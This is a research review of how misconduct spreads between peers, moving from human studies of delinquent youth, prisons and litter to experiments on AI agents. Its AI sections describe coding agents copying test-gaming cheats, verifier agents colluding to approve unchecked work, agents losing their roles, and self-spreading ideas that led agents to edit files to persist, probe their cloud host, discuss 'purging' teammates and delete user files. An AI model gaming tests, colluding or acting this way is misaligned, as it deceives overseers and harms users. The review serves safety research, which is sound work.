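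Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, found other weaknesses in the evidence. In the first experiment, the teenagers' own reports of smoking showed a significant difference between the groups, but breath tests did not. In the second, counsellors worked mostly with individual boys, and the harm appeared only about thirty years after treatment ended.

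Weiss and colleagues combined 66 studies of treatments for conduct problems. Treatments that included a peer group improved behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.68 for those without one, and were less likely to have a negative effect (8% against 12%). Harm seemed most likely for aggressive or delinquent 10- to 14-year-olds in groups with no better-behaved members, but their behaviour still improved by 0.52 standard deviations on average. Of 18 tests for harm from grouping, 17 showed no support for it.

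This is good evidence against the claim that group treatment generally makes teenagers worse. It is weaker evidence that deviancy training doesn't occur in the groups, because a good treatment could outweigh it and the studies being compared used different treatments. Weiss and colleagues also found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, for treatments both with and without peer groups. They did not dispute that deviancy training happens among friends, but argued that teenagers already spend so much time with delinquent friends that a weekly session adds little.

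Gottfredson's team looked for deviancy training directly, in after-school programmes at five American middle schools. Observers coded about 3,000 five-minute intervals. When a pupil acted violently, pretended to, or talked about violence, 78% of other pupils' responses were rewarding, while 80% of the adults' responses were neutral. Pupils rewarded defiant behaviour less often in structured activities such as lessons (55–57% of responses) than in looser ones such as snack time (69–76%).

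Approval of misconduct was common, but pupils randomly assigned to the programmes behaved no worse at the end of the year than those assigned to stay out. It remained uncertain whether the approval changed anyone's later behaviour. Gottfredson described all research on deviancy training up to 2010 as correlational, and proposed an experiment that would randomly vary whether teachers and peers could show approval.

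### Juvenile offenders held together

Studies of prisons also avoid the problem that people choose their friends, because inmates don't choose who serves time with them. In *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007) studied 8,216 juveniles released from 169 correctional facilities in Florida over two years. Officials did not place the juveniles at random, so the economists compared those who had been in the same facility at different times, as arrivals and releases changed the mix of companions. Within a facility, this mix was almost unrelated to a juvenile's own predicted risk of reoffending, as expected if the timing was due to chance.

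For some crimes, juveniles who already had a history of the crime were more likely to reoffend if more of their companions in custody had one too. Juveniles with no history of a crime were no more likely to take it up after exposure to others who had committed it. Among those with a history of burglary, 13.6% faced a new burglary charge within a year of release. Raising the share of companions with such a history by one standard deviation, or 16 percentage points, increased this to 16.6%. For serious drug offences, an increase of one standard deviation, or 10 points, raised the rate from 28.5% to 31.6%. The economists also found effects for petty theft, minor drug offences, aggravated assault and serious sex offences, but no clear effect for car theft, robbery, grand larceny or weapons offences in the sample as a whole.

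Inmates cannot watch each other commit burglaries, so this is transmission without imitation in the strict sense. They may have exchanged techniques, contacts or encouragement. Bayer and colleagues could not separate these, but they found larger effects in day programmes, where offenders from the same area continued to live at home. This is consistent with the formation of local criminal networks.

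Damm and Gorinas, in *Prison as a Criminal School*, found the same pattern in records of the entire Danish prison population. Inmates became more likely to repeat their own kind of crime but did not learn new kinds. But other research has found that sharing a cell with a more experienced offender had either no effect or a deterrent one.

It is also unclear who is most susceptible. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston followed up the Adolescent Transitions Program and found that the groups especially affected the teenagers who were least delinquent at the start. This seems to contradict the Florida result, but the two studies measured different things. A teenager who isn't yet delinquent may start smoking because others in the group do, while a convicted car thief who meets burglars may have little reason to take up burglary. Together, the studies suggest that peers are more likely to move people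 towards acts they were already close to committing.

### Visible rule-breaking

People can also copy strangers they never meet, by seeing what those strangers left behind. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated two kinds of norm that earlier research had often treated as one. A *descriptive norm* is what most people do, and an *injunctive norm* is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict. In a car park full of litter, for example, everyone knows that littering is wrong but can see that many people do it.

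Cialdini and colleagues found that people littered more in places that were already littered. They also reported that a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place made people litter less. Their explanation was that it drew attention to how clean everyone else had left the place. FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 replication in which people again littered more in littered places, but the effect of a single piece went in the opposite direction. How people respond to a lone violation is therefore unsettled, and the models of conformity and contagion disagree about that case.

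In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, reminding people that others disapprove of littering reduced it in both clean and dirty places, even when they were reminded somewhere other than where they could litter. Drawing attention to what others do worked in a much narrower range of situations. In three experiments with 552 adults, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had directed their attention to it.

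Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, claimed that seeing one rule broken makes people more likely to break other rules. They ran six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, which The Wilson Quarterly (2009) describes, signs at a car park told customers not to lock bicycles to a fence and to walk about 220 yards to another entrance. 73% of people took the detour when four bicycles stood near the fence but were not locked to it, compared with only 18% when the bicycles were locked to it against the rule. Yong (2008), in *The spread of disorder*, reports that graffiti could double the number of people who littered or stole.

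These effects are very large, but later work points to smaller ones. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) criticised how the team ran and analysed the experiments. Volker (2017) repeated and extended the experiments in 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, and found a smaller absolute effect than the original work suggested. In another set of experiments, signs of disorder made people more likely to steal an envelope containing 5 euros, but not one containing 100 euros. The evidence supports a modest spread of minor rule-breaking, but gives little reason to think that litter or graffiti leads to serious crime.

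### What a bad example conveys

Someone who sees a broken rule can learn that breaking it is possible, that nobody punishes it, or that people normally do it. The fence experiment changes all of these at once, so it can't show which one led people to go through the gap. The Florida study suggests that knowing an act is possible is not enough to make someone do it, because juveniles without a burglary record had the same chance to hear how burglary is done, and it made no measurable difference to them.

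People may come to see misconduct as normal, not just possible, when others approve of it. At one of Gottfredson's after-school sites, a popular group leader laughed and smiled at pupils' stories about drugs. Pupils there came to see illegal and risky behaviour as more common and acceptable than the control pupils did, by 0.30 standard deviations. Gottfredson warned that this could be due to chance or to something else about the leader, so the result only suggests a hypothesis for experiments to test. Researchers can run such experiments more easily on AI agents, because they control the agents' teammates, messages and rewards.

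The size of the effects in people is a poor guide to their size in agents. Part of the reward in deviancy training is reputation. A teenager who brags about stealing gains standing with friends he will see again. An agent whose context is cleared after each task has no lasting reputation to gain or lose, unless a shared record preserves one. Fear of punishment may also differ. A passer-by may take graffiti that nobody has cleaned up as a sign that litterers won't be fined either. There is no reason to assume that an agent has a fear of punishment for such a sign to weaken, although training that penalised cheating could make it respond similarly to signs of who is watching.

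People also differ in upbringing and experience, which limits how far a bad example spreads. Burglars in a Florida facility could strengthen one another's habits without affecting the juveniles around them. Copies of one base model lack this variety, so where a mixed human population had a rise of three percentage points, the copies could have a far larger rise or none.

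## Experiments on cheating copied between coding agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments, with 20,111 agent sessions, on how AI agents copy cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid filed the design, the planned analysis and a predicted range for every result, which makes it hard to pick favourable comparisons afterwards.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

The problems come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built from existing programming problems. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the version Vaid mostly used, one expected value is wrong, so code that passes every test has almost certainly broken the rules.

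Each agent had its own copy of a problem and could read files, write code and run the tests. The instructions forbade it to change or bypass the tests or to treat test inputs specially. They told it to write ABORT and explain why if it could not finish the task as specified, so it always had an honest alternative to cheating.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Most records labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". In the basic set-up, an automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. An "acceptance sentence" in the instructions told agents that the labels worked this way.

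Vaid counted cheats using a program that flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then reviewed every flagged submission and a tenth of the rest, without being told which condition each came from. They classified code as cheating if it singled out particular test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to pass a test, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. The models confirmed only 78% of the flags in the first experiment, but at least 99% after Vaid revised the program.

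Zhong and colleagues had no standard solutions for this group of problems, so they could not check each altered test. A few tests may have unintended faults. These faults should have little effect on Vaid's comparisons, which are between agents working on the same problems.

### Cheating in small teams

Vaid's best-known figures are cheating rates of 94% after an accepted cheat and 4% after only honest work. They come from teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked on 17 problems for three rounds. The acceptance sentence was enough to start the cheating in these teams, without anyone planting a cheat.

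The gap between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the influence of teammates, because agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. If every agent had the average first-round chance of cheating, 33%, a team of four would have an all-honest first round about one time in five, and a team of 16 about one time in 600. The all-honest records therefore came mainly from small teams, or from problems on which few agents were likely to cheat anyway. Like friends who share a neighbourhood, teammates may behave alike partly because they share a problem, not only because they influence one another.

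Vaid's later experiments avoid this problem. They used a planted record containing the code of a real cheater from the earlier teams, and changed one feature at a time. Nearly every agent still copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted". The influence is large, even if the 90-point gap does not measure it cleanly.

### Permission or method

Seeing a colleague's cheat accepted could lead an agent to conclude that nobody enforces the rule. The cheat could also give the agent finished code that it only has to adapt. These two effects need different remedies, because better labels would remove the apparent permission but leave the code visible.

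The acceptance sentence is good evidence that agents cheat more when they believe cheating is allowed. It made agents that read it beside an empty record cheat far more often than lone agents did, even though it describes no trick and they had no code to copy. The effect of the label also supports this explanation, since agents copied an identical cheat less often when the record called it rejected.

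But most of them still copied the cheat, even though its rejection gave them no sign that cheating was allowed. Many of these agents could presumably have invented the trick themselves, as a third of first-round agents did, so the code in the record more likely drew their attention to the option and saved them the work. Vaid also showed the cheat to some agents working alone, as a code snippet with no attribution or label. This comes closer to supplying only a method, though an agent might read working code placed in its task as a hint to use it.

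Agents also copy code that nobody has approved. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed security-critical code from real software projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, the share of secure results was 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The agents had no label to follow and no reward for copying.

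When breaking a rule takes no special know-how, signs of the likely penalty or reward seem to matter more to agents. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models each chose a supplier for a company. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others, and a model could break the rule just by picking a cheaper one. When the instructions mentioned a small and unlikely fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 8% of trials. This rose to 92% when the instructions also said that a peer had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a weaker effect. It lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models, by 28 and 41 percentage points, though many of the models already complied too rarely for compliance to fall much.

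Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied another rule that takes no skill to break. Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to approve it only after receiving the partner's complete log, which never fit into the message channel. Because approval was usually rewarded, pairs came to approve work without the log. Cahyono then replaced one partner with a fresh agent and stopped the reward. The remaining partner kept approving unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, but the newcomer never did. With the reward on, many newcomers soon did the same as their partners.

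Permission alone or a method alone can therefore lead an agent to cheat. In Vaid's main set-up, a single entry in the record gives an agent both, and agents almost always copy the cheating.

### Networks of 256 agents

A team file shows one cheat to everybody. To test whether cheating could spread further, Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. Some networks had random links, while others placed the agents on a grid, so that neighbours often shared other neighbours.

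Where the cheat spread, between 11% and 30% of agents cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid controlled only the first cheater's position, but the agents did not choose their neighbours, so the gap can't come from cheaters seeking each other out.

These figures give a rough estimate of $R$, the number of new cheaters that each cheater produces. The first cheater has six neighbours, each with a 44% chance of starting to cheat, so its $R$ is about 2.6. On the grid, a newly converted agent's six neighbours include the first cheater and two agents that had already seen the first cheater's work. Only the other three are newly exposed, so $R$ falls to about 1.3. In a random network nearly five are newly exposed, and $R$ is about 2.2. Both estimates are above one, the level at which a habit can sustain itself, but they are probably somewhat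 too high, because the 44% includes agents with several cheating neighbours. The networks ran for only four rounds, too few to show where the spread would have stopped.

### A trick or a value

An agent that has copied one cheat may have learned a trick for one problem, or it may have become more willing to cheat in general. In Vaid's follow-up tests, the effect of the first cheat on how the agent handled a second problem depended largely on whether that cheat was still in the agent's context.

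Seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation raised cheating by 38 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points (84 conversations per group). When a fresh agent had only its predecessor's notes, the gap was seven points, with a margin of about ten (168 agents per group), which is consistent with no effect. On the second problem that Vaid used in the networks, none of 3,055 sessions produced a cheat. A general readiness to cheat should have shown up there, unless no agent would be tempted to cheat on that problem.

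In Cahyono's experiment, pairs of agents that could still see their history kept approving each other's unverified work after being told that the reward had stopped. They did so in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes with the three models. Repetition alone does not explain this, because agents with a record of mostly rejections switched to approval almost at once when a new rule allowed it. Wiping both agents' memory ended the habit in every case.

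Agents in the study by Sun and colleagues were similarly selective. In a second set of tasks, they built web applications alongside finished, unrelated ones. When the finished applications had security flaws that could also occur in the new code, the agents wrote less secure code. Other kinds of flaws had only small and inconsistent effects, so seeing bad work did not make the agents careless in general.

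These results suggest that the agents copied a trick, or at most picked up a habit that depends on what is in their context. None of the experiments checked whether agents still misbehaved on a new task after the example and the reward for cheating were removed, which is the test that would show an adopted value.

### Which models copy

Vaid ran the first 14 experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and then repeated key conditions on others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat in 84 trials, which puts its true rate under these conditions below about 4%. Ozer and colleagues also found no cheating among 180 Opus 5.5 agents and 180 Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents, even though more than 90% of the agents that had a teammate's message waiting for them read it.

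In that experiment, a teammate's message had the most effect on models whose agents had not yet settled on an approach. Among agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% cheated when the teammate was silent, 98% when it admitted to cheating and 45% when it described an honest solution. Most of these agents had tried honest code first. By contrast, 86% of the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol had already written in the expected answer before the teammate said anything. Averaging across models hides this difference, because the bad example changed the average cheating rate by only about three percentage points.

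Opus 5.5 had a clean record in Vaid's experiment, but it was one of the five models that wrote less secure code beside insecure code. When Sun and colleagues asked it to review the flawed results, it found the flaw in 64% of them, so it could evidently have avoided many of these mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that Vaid's instructions named the forbidden act, while the basic version of the security tasks did not warn the agents about existing flaws.

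In another study, the developers' models rank in almost the opposite order. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained two small open models with a flawed grader until they cheated habitually. They then gave samples of passing code from these two models to 14 other models as reference material for new problems. The table shows how often six of the 14 cheated after seeing code from the more influential of the two trained models. The last column covers only problems on which the first attempt failed and the model could try again.

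| Model | First attempt, 3 examples | First attempt, 10 examples | Retries, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.5% |

In this study, a Claude model copied cheating the most and an OpenAI model hardly copied it at all. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they tested different model versions, but they also differ in other ways that could change how the same models rank.

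The prompt that Hu and colleagues gave the copying models contained no rule against hacks. Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model cheats. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. A model that obeys explicit prohibitions but often cheats without them would do well in Vaid's experiments and badly in those of Hu and colleagues.

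The problems Hu and colleagues used also had honest solutions. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of three known tricks and failed a stricter check, so a model that solved a problem was not counted as hacking it, even if it would have cheated had it been unable to solve it. GPT-5.5's low hacking rate may therefore partly reflect its skill at solving the problems, and the rise to 14.5% on retries is consistent with this.

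Finally, the examples came from other problems, so copying the cheating depended on recognizing that the trick would carry over. The second source's trick looked out of place in a solution, and with that source Opus 4.7 cheated in only 15% to 19% of submissions. No single rate describes how readily a model copies cheating, so a developer who wants to know has to test the model under the instructions it will actually have.

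### From one coder to the next

Hu and colleagues also built chains of six coders, all running the same model. Each coder saw passing submissions by the one before, and only the first saw the original cheat's work. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating ones. On problems that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and it grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

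A short derivation explains why difficulty matters. Let $x$ be the share of passing submissions that are hacks, and let each coder see $k$ of them. While $x$ is small, the chance of seeing one hack is about $kx$. Suppose that a coder who sees one then hacks successfully with probability $\theta$, and that a coder who sees none passes honestly with probability $u$. Only passing work is handed on, so the next share is

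$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, $R$ is 0.6 on problems that the model solves 80% of the time, and the hack dies out. On problems it solves 25% of the time, $R$ is 2 and the hack spreads. This is because the grader filters out failed attempts, which leaves fewer honest solutions to compete with the hack on harder problems, even though the chance of copying is the same. The formula assumes that no agent hacks without an example, but Vaid's first-round agents did.

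In the Gemini chains where cheating increased, later coders' comments defended the hack more often and more persuasively. Qwen3-235B cheated in 87% of its submissions when given ten examples by the sixth coder, compared with 16% when given ten by the original source. The comments may not fully explain this difference, because later coders also hid the trick in otherwise normal code.

Cheating can spread between coding agents even when there is no code to imitate. When the more influential source wrote plans instead of programs, every model that received the plans produced some hacks, on up to 16% of problems in a single attempt. Plans from an untrained copy of the source's base model led to none. This spread may be due more to following instructions than to imitation, since a coder's job is to carry out the plan.

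Cheating can become more common through selection, even when no agent copies it. Hu and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to assign each problem to one of four coders, based on the coders' past work and pass records. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. In a real team, this would also expose the other agents to more of the cheater's code.

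### Planted cheats and few problems

Nearly all of these results come from short programming problems with a visible test. Vaid used at most 20 problems, so the thousands of sessions give precise estimates for those problems but little evidence about others. In longer projects, an agent may have no single test to beat, and colleagues may have to work with the code afterwards.

Researchers also supplied most of the first cheats, by planting a file, scripting a teammate or training a source. This makes the comparisons clean but does not show how often such examples would arise in ordinary work. The first round in Vaid's teams shows that they can arise without researchers supplying them when the instructions reward passing tests.

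Paglieri and colleagues (2026) report another such case in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. As Vaid summarises it, some agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. In Vaid's own experiments, warnings from honest agents largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat, which may be one reason why reporting was not enough. Few agents try to correct a colleague anyway. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the two Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in about nine out of ten final reports, but only two agents replied to the teammate.

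## Experiments on persuasion and self-spreading ideas

Most of the cheating coders copied a trick from code they could read. Agents can also change one another through conversation alone, and may pass on an attitude, a role or a belief this way.

### Playing beside a malicious agent

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested whether contact with a badly behaved agent changes other agents. Groups of three agents played social dilemmas, games that set a player's own gain or safety against the good of the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each game had five rounds, and in each round the agents chatted briefly before making a decision.

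Before and after each game, the researchers asked one player yes/no questions about 12 traits. In some games, all three players had the same short instruction to be a competitive game player. In others, the questioned player had only this instruction, the second player was also told to value the well-being of others, and the third was told to win by any means, including lies. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the questioned player's scores for four antisocial traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, the belief that ends justify means, and willingness to manipulate people.

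| Model | Three ordinary players | With one benevolent and one malicious player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 |

Only two of the four models became clearly more antisocial. The first column can't show contagion from a malicious player, because there was none, and the competitive setting alone may have caused the change. The malicious player's effect is the difference between the columns, which is about 25 points for Llama, nine for DeepSeek and less than two for the others.

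The effect on Llama is large, but imitation is only one possible explanation. A malicious player both talks and defects, and losing points to a defector could make a player's answers more hostile regardless of the chat. Games against a silent program that made the same moves would show how much of the effect comes from the talk.

### Agents that lose their role

An agent talking with another agent sometimes drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's, which Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) call "echoing" in their paper of that name. In one conversation, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to put together packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted its proposal.

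The team ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between customers' and sellers' agents in car sales, hotel booking and supply-chain purchasing. GPT-4o read the conversations afterwards and marked any loss of role. It agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. Depending on the kind of trade, echoing occurred in 2% to 10% of conversations for GPT-5 and in 64% to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less often than models that did not (32.8% against 37.7%), and more reasoning made no difference. Since 93% of conversations ended in a deal, an operator who counted only completed deals would have missed the problem.

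Customers' agents took on the seller's role more often than sellers' agents took on the customer's. If echoing were simple imitation, both sides should do it about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of business roles. A customer's agent may therefore be returning to a familiar role, much as a chain of learners returns to its shared prior. However, the comparison is uneven because the team tested 22 versions of the customer and only three of the seller.

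Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, late in conversations that often ended before the tenth turn. This would fit an agent losing track of its instructions as other text accumulates. When the researchers made agents state their role in every message, echoing fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested, which also suggests that the agents were more likely losing track of their role than being persuaded. In either case, the customer can end up with a worse deal even if the agent's values haven't changed.

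### Strengthening a belief and implanting one

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attempts to change an agent's beliefs, which neither side made in those negotiations. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, played 3,309 characters, each with the age, religion, politics and other attributes of a real respondent to an American survey. A second copy, the influencer, looked for a belief that mattered to each character, such as that retirement improves the quality of life. The character also picked a belief it cared little about, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Over a 30-turn conversation, the influencer then tried to make the character more extreme about one of the two. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.

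Every five turns, and outside the conversation, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was and how it felt about supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give, and whether it would back violent protest or go to war for the belief. Pressure raised all six measures above the controls for both kinds of belief, although support for violent protest rose only after about ten turns, and only slightly, when the belief was unimportant. To compare the two kinds, the researchers calculated

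$$\Delta = (R_{\text{push}} - R_{\text{control}}) - (P_{\text{push}} - P_{\text{control}}),$$

where $R$ is a score for the important belief and $P$ the same score for the unimportant one. $\Delta$ was positive on every measure, so the influencer achieved more by reinforcing a belief than by implanting one. But the new belief gained ground too, unlike new kinds of crime among the juvenile offenders in Florida.

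Scores could also rise during a conversation because an agent agrees with everything. To check for this, when a character's important belief was under pressure, the researchers also asked the character about a belief it had named as related and about the unimportant belief. Scores for the related belief rose along with those for the targeted belief, while scores for the unimportant belief stayed low.

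That rules out blanket agreement, but the agent could still have been playing a role. One character named quiet family evenings as a belief related to retirement, and an agent playing a fanatic about retirement could be expected to give fanatical answers about those evenings too. The agent also gave up nothing by pledging money and time. Sometimes it broke character and replied that it was a neutral AI with no feelings, time or money to give, but leaving out those answers did not change the overall result.

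### The simulated prison

Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that social learning among agents could lead to malicious behaviour, and they cite an experiment from *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024). The experiment is weak evidence for claims about imitation. In each pair of agents, one played a guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers varied the personalities in the agents' instructions and used automatic classifiers to score each message for toxicity, harassment and violence. Three of the five models tested kept to their roles well enough for analysis.

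The guard's assigned personality mattered most. The share of toxic messages was about 38 percentage points higher with an abusive guard than with a respectful one, but only about eight points higher with a rebellious prisoner than with a peaceful one. Hostility also appeared when the instructions gave the agents roles but no personalities. It usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined, whereas it would be more likely to escalate if the two agents were copying each other.

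Campedelli and colleagues also tested whether hostility from one agent predicted hostility from the other in the next turn. At most 25% of conversations in any scenario showed a significant link, and they concluded that there was no pattern of action and reaction. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Chance alone would produce a significant link in about 5% of conversations, so a rate of 25% leaves room for some influence, and with only nine or ten messages from each agent, the test could easily miss a real link. Still, the experiment gives no positive evidence of imitation. It supports the view that an assigned role can bring out hostility without any example to follow.

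### Ideas that make agents pass them on

In all these experiments, the influence stopped at the agent's immediate partners. An idea can travel further only if the agents it reaches pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for ideas or goals that lead their hosts, the agents that adopt them, to spread them. Studying these offered a way to test something similar to what the AI Safety Camp team had argued without data, that a tendency could keep spreading after its first carrier was gone.

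The researchers had a language model write and revise candidate texts, and kept those that spread best. Their results therefore show what can happen when someone deliberately tries to create ideas that spread, but they provide little evidence of how often such ideas would arise on their own.

The first setting was a team of six agents with a shared coding project. The agents could message one another and keep private notes. One agent started with the idea in its instructions and could only send messages. Two of the ideas were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the moral status of AI), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people).

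At the end of a run, the other agents learned that their context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A language model scored these notes from 0 to 3 for advocacy of the idea, and only a 3 counted as infection. This strict standard can miss an agent that acts on an idea without recording it. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, wrote nothing about AI welfare in its notes, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

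Some teams completely changed what they were working on. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their coding tasks to plan software for translating whale calls. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash that adopted the idea of AI supremacy often altered files so the idea would survive a restart, and in one of 20 trials they probed the cloud system they were running on. They also discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined, sometimes in exchanges that did not include the agent that first held the idea.

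The second setting was a chain. Two agents met, took ten turns each, and then lost everything in their context but kept their files. One file held standing instructions, which the agent could edit and the system placed in its context whenever it started. An idea could therefore make another hop, from the newcomer to the next agent, only if it got into the newcomer's files.

After each meeting, a language model read the newcomer's files to judge whether the agent was infected. For ideas that called for a particular act, the files had to contain both the idea and directions likely to make the agent share it at its next meeting. For ideologies, any content the agent was likely to pass on was enough. Infected agents then met new partners. Following all of them would have required more and more meetings, so the researchers ran a fixed number at each hop and divided them among the current carriers.

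### Which agents adopted the ideas

Harmful ideas spread less easily than benign ones. In the coding team, the benign ideas reached agents on every model, apart from the problem with DeepSeek's notes. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

A model that resisted an openly hostile ideology could still spread other harmful ideas. The researchers also used the chain to test four ideas that called for an act, from writing a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible. The texts presented the acts as useful or routine, so an agent could carry them out without accepting a harmful aim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these ideas as well. It removed the text and warned its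 partner even when the researchers put the text in its standing instructions. A model's general capability was therefore a poor guide to its resistance.

An agent's instructions also affected how easily ideas spread. Agents with empty standing instructions were the most susceptible. Those with coding tasks spread the ideas less, mostly because carriers focused on the work and failed to mention them. This protection is fragile because the carrier still has the idea in its files. A colourful personality gave little protection, and an agent that talked like a pirate took up one of the harmful acts in character. When the instructions described the meeting as part of a social network, agents trusted the messages less and infection fell. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped infection almost entirely.

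In the coding team, the idea spread much more widely when the first carrier could write to everyone than when it could reach only one teammate, which could then write to the rest. Few of the rest adopted the idea in that second arrangement. Much of the success in the open arrangement was therefore due to one persistent agent writing to five others, which resembles a broadcast more than an epidemic. The texts had also been selected in the open arrangement, where they had little need to be passed on by a second agent.

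Ideas did even worse on a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted them and reposts lost most of the original text. Only combining the idea with ordinary malware partly worked. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas but no clear case of sustained spread.

### How an ideology fades while the idea spreads

The most surprising result was that in some chains of up to ten hops, the idea drifted as it was retold. It kept spreading to newcomers as readily as before, but its ideology weakened or turned into something else.

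Papadopoulos and colleagues could see this because they measured infection and ideology separately. They used the state of an agent's files to determine whether it was infected. To measure its ideology, they let the agent look through its files, asked it questions that a believer would answer differently from a non-believer, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. In one question about AI welfare, for instance, they asked for help shutting down a fleet of outdated agents.

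One chain started with the idea of United States supremacy. An early carrier told its partner that AI agents could exist only because of American technology, and offered to send a document about this. Some hops later, another carrier introduced a document about how agents depend on a stable x86/Linux system, the type of processor and operating system its own sandbox used. The general claim that agents depend on some foundation had survived, along with the habit of keeping a document about it and telling the next agent. The agent still counted as infected by the looser test, even though the new version no longer mentioned America and would not lead an agent to favour one country over another.

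Such changes seem to have had two causes. Agents retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it easier for them to accept. They also merged it with their standing instructions. In a chain about AI supremacy, a late carrier said it was waiting for humans to set its goals. It also described itself as resourceful and direct, which came from the default instructions that every newcomer started with.

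Selection explains why the infection rate did not fall at the same time. A version can lose its ideology and still be passed on, but one that no longer prompts its host to share it stops spreading at the next hop. In terms of Price's equation, selection preserves the tendency to spread, while changes during transmission gradually remove the rest.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can get. Let $p$ be the chance that a meeting produces a carrier of any version, and $q$ the chance that a new carrier's version keeps the original ideology, if the old carrier's did. The infection rate depends only on $p$. If a lost ideology never returns, the share of carriers that still hold it after $n$ hops is $q^n$, which for $q = 0.9$ and ten hops is 35%. When each carrier meets $c$ newcomers, the average number of new carriers it produces is

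$$R_{\text{any version}} = pc, \qquad R_{\text{original}} = pqc.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $c = 3$ and $q = 0.6$, these are 1.5 and 0.9, so the first is above the contagion threshold of 1 and the second is below it. The family of ideas grows while the original ideology dies out. This is only a rough picture, because ideologies in the experiment faded gradually, but it shows why a steady infection rate is no evidence that a message is arriving intact.

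The drift also resembles what happens in a chain of learners with a shared prior, but different chains had not reached the same ideas after ten hops. The chain about America ended with a note on computer systems, while one about AI welfare lost its stance on rights but kept a custom of treating each new agent as a mind that matters.

### Why faithful copying is difficult

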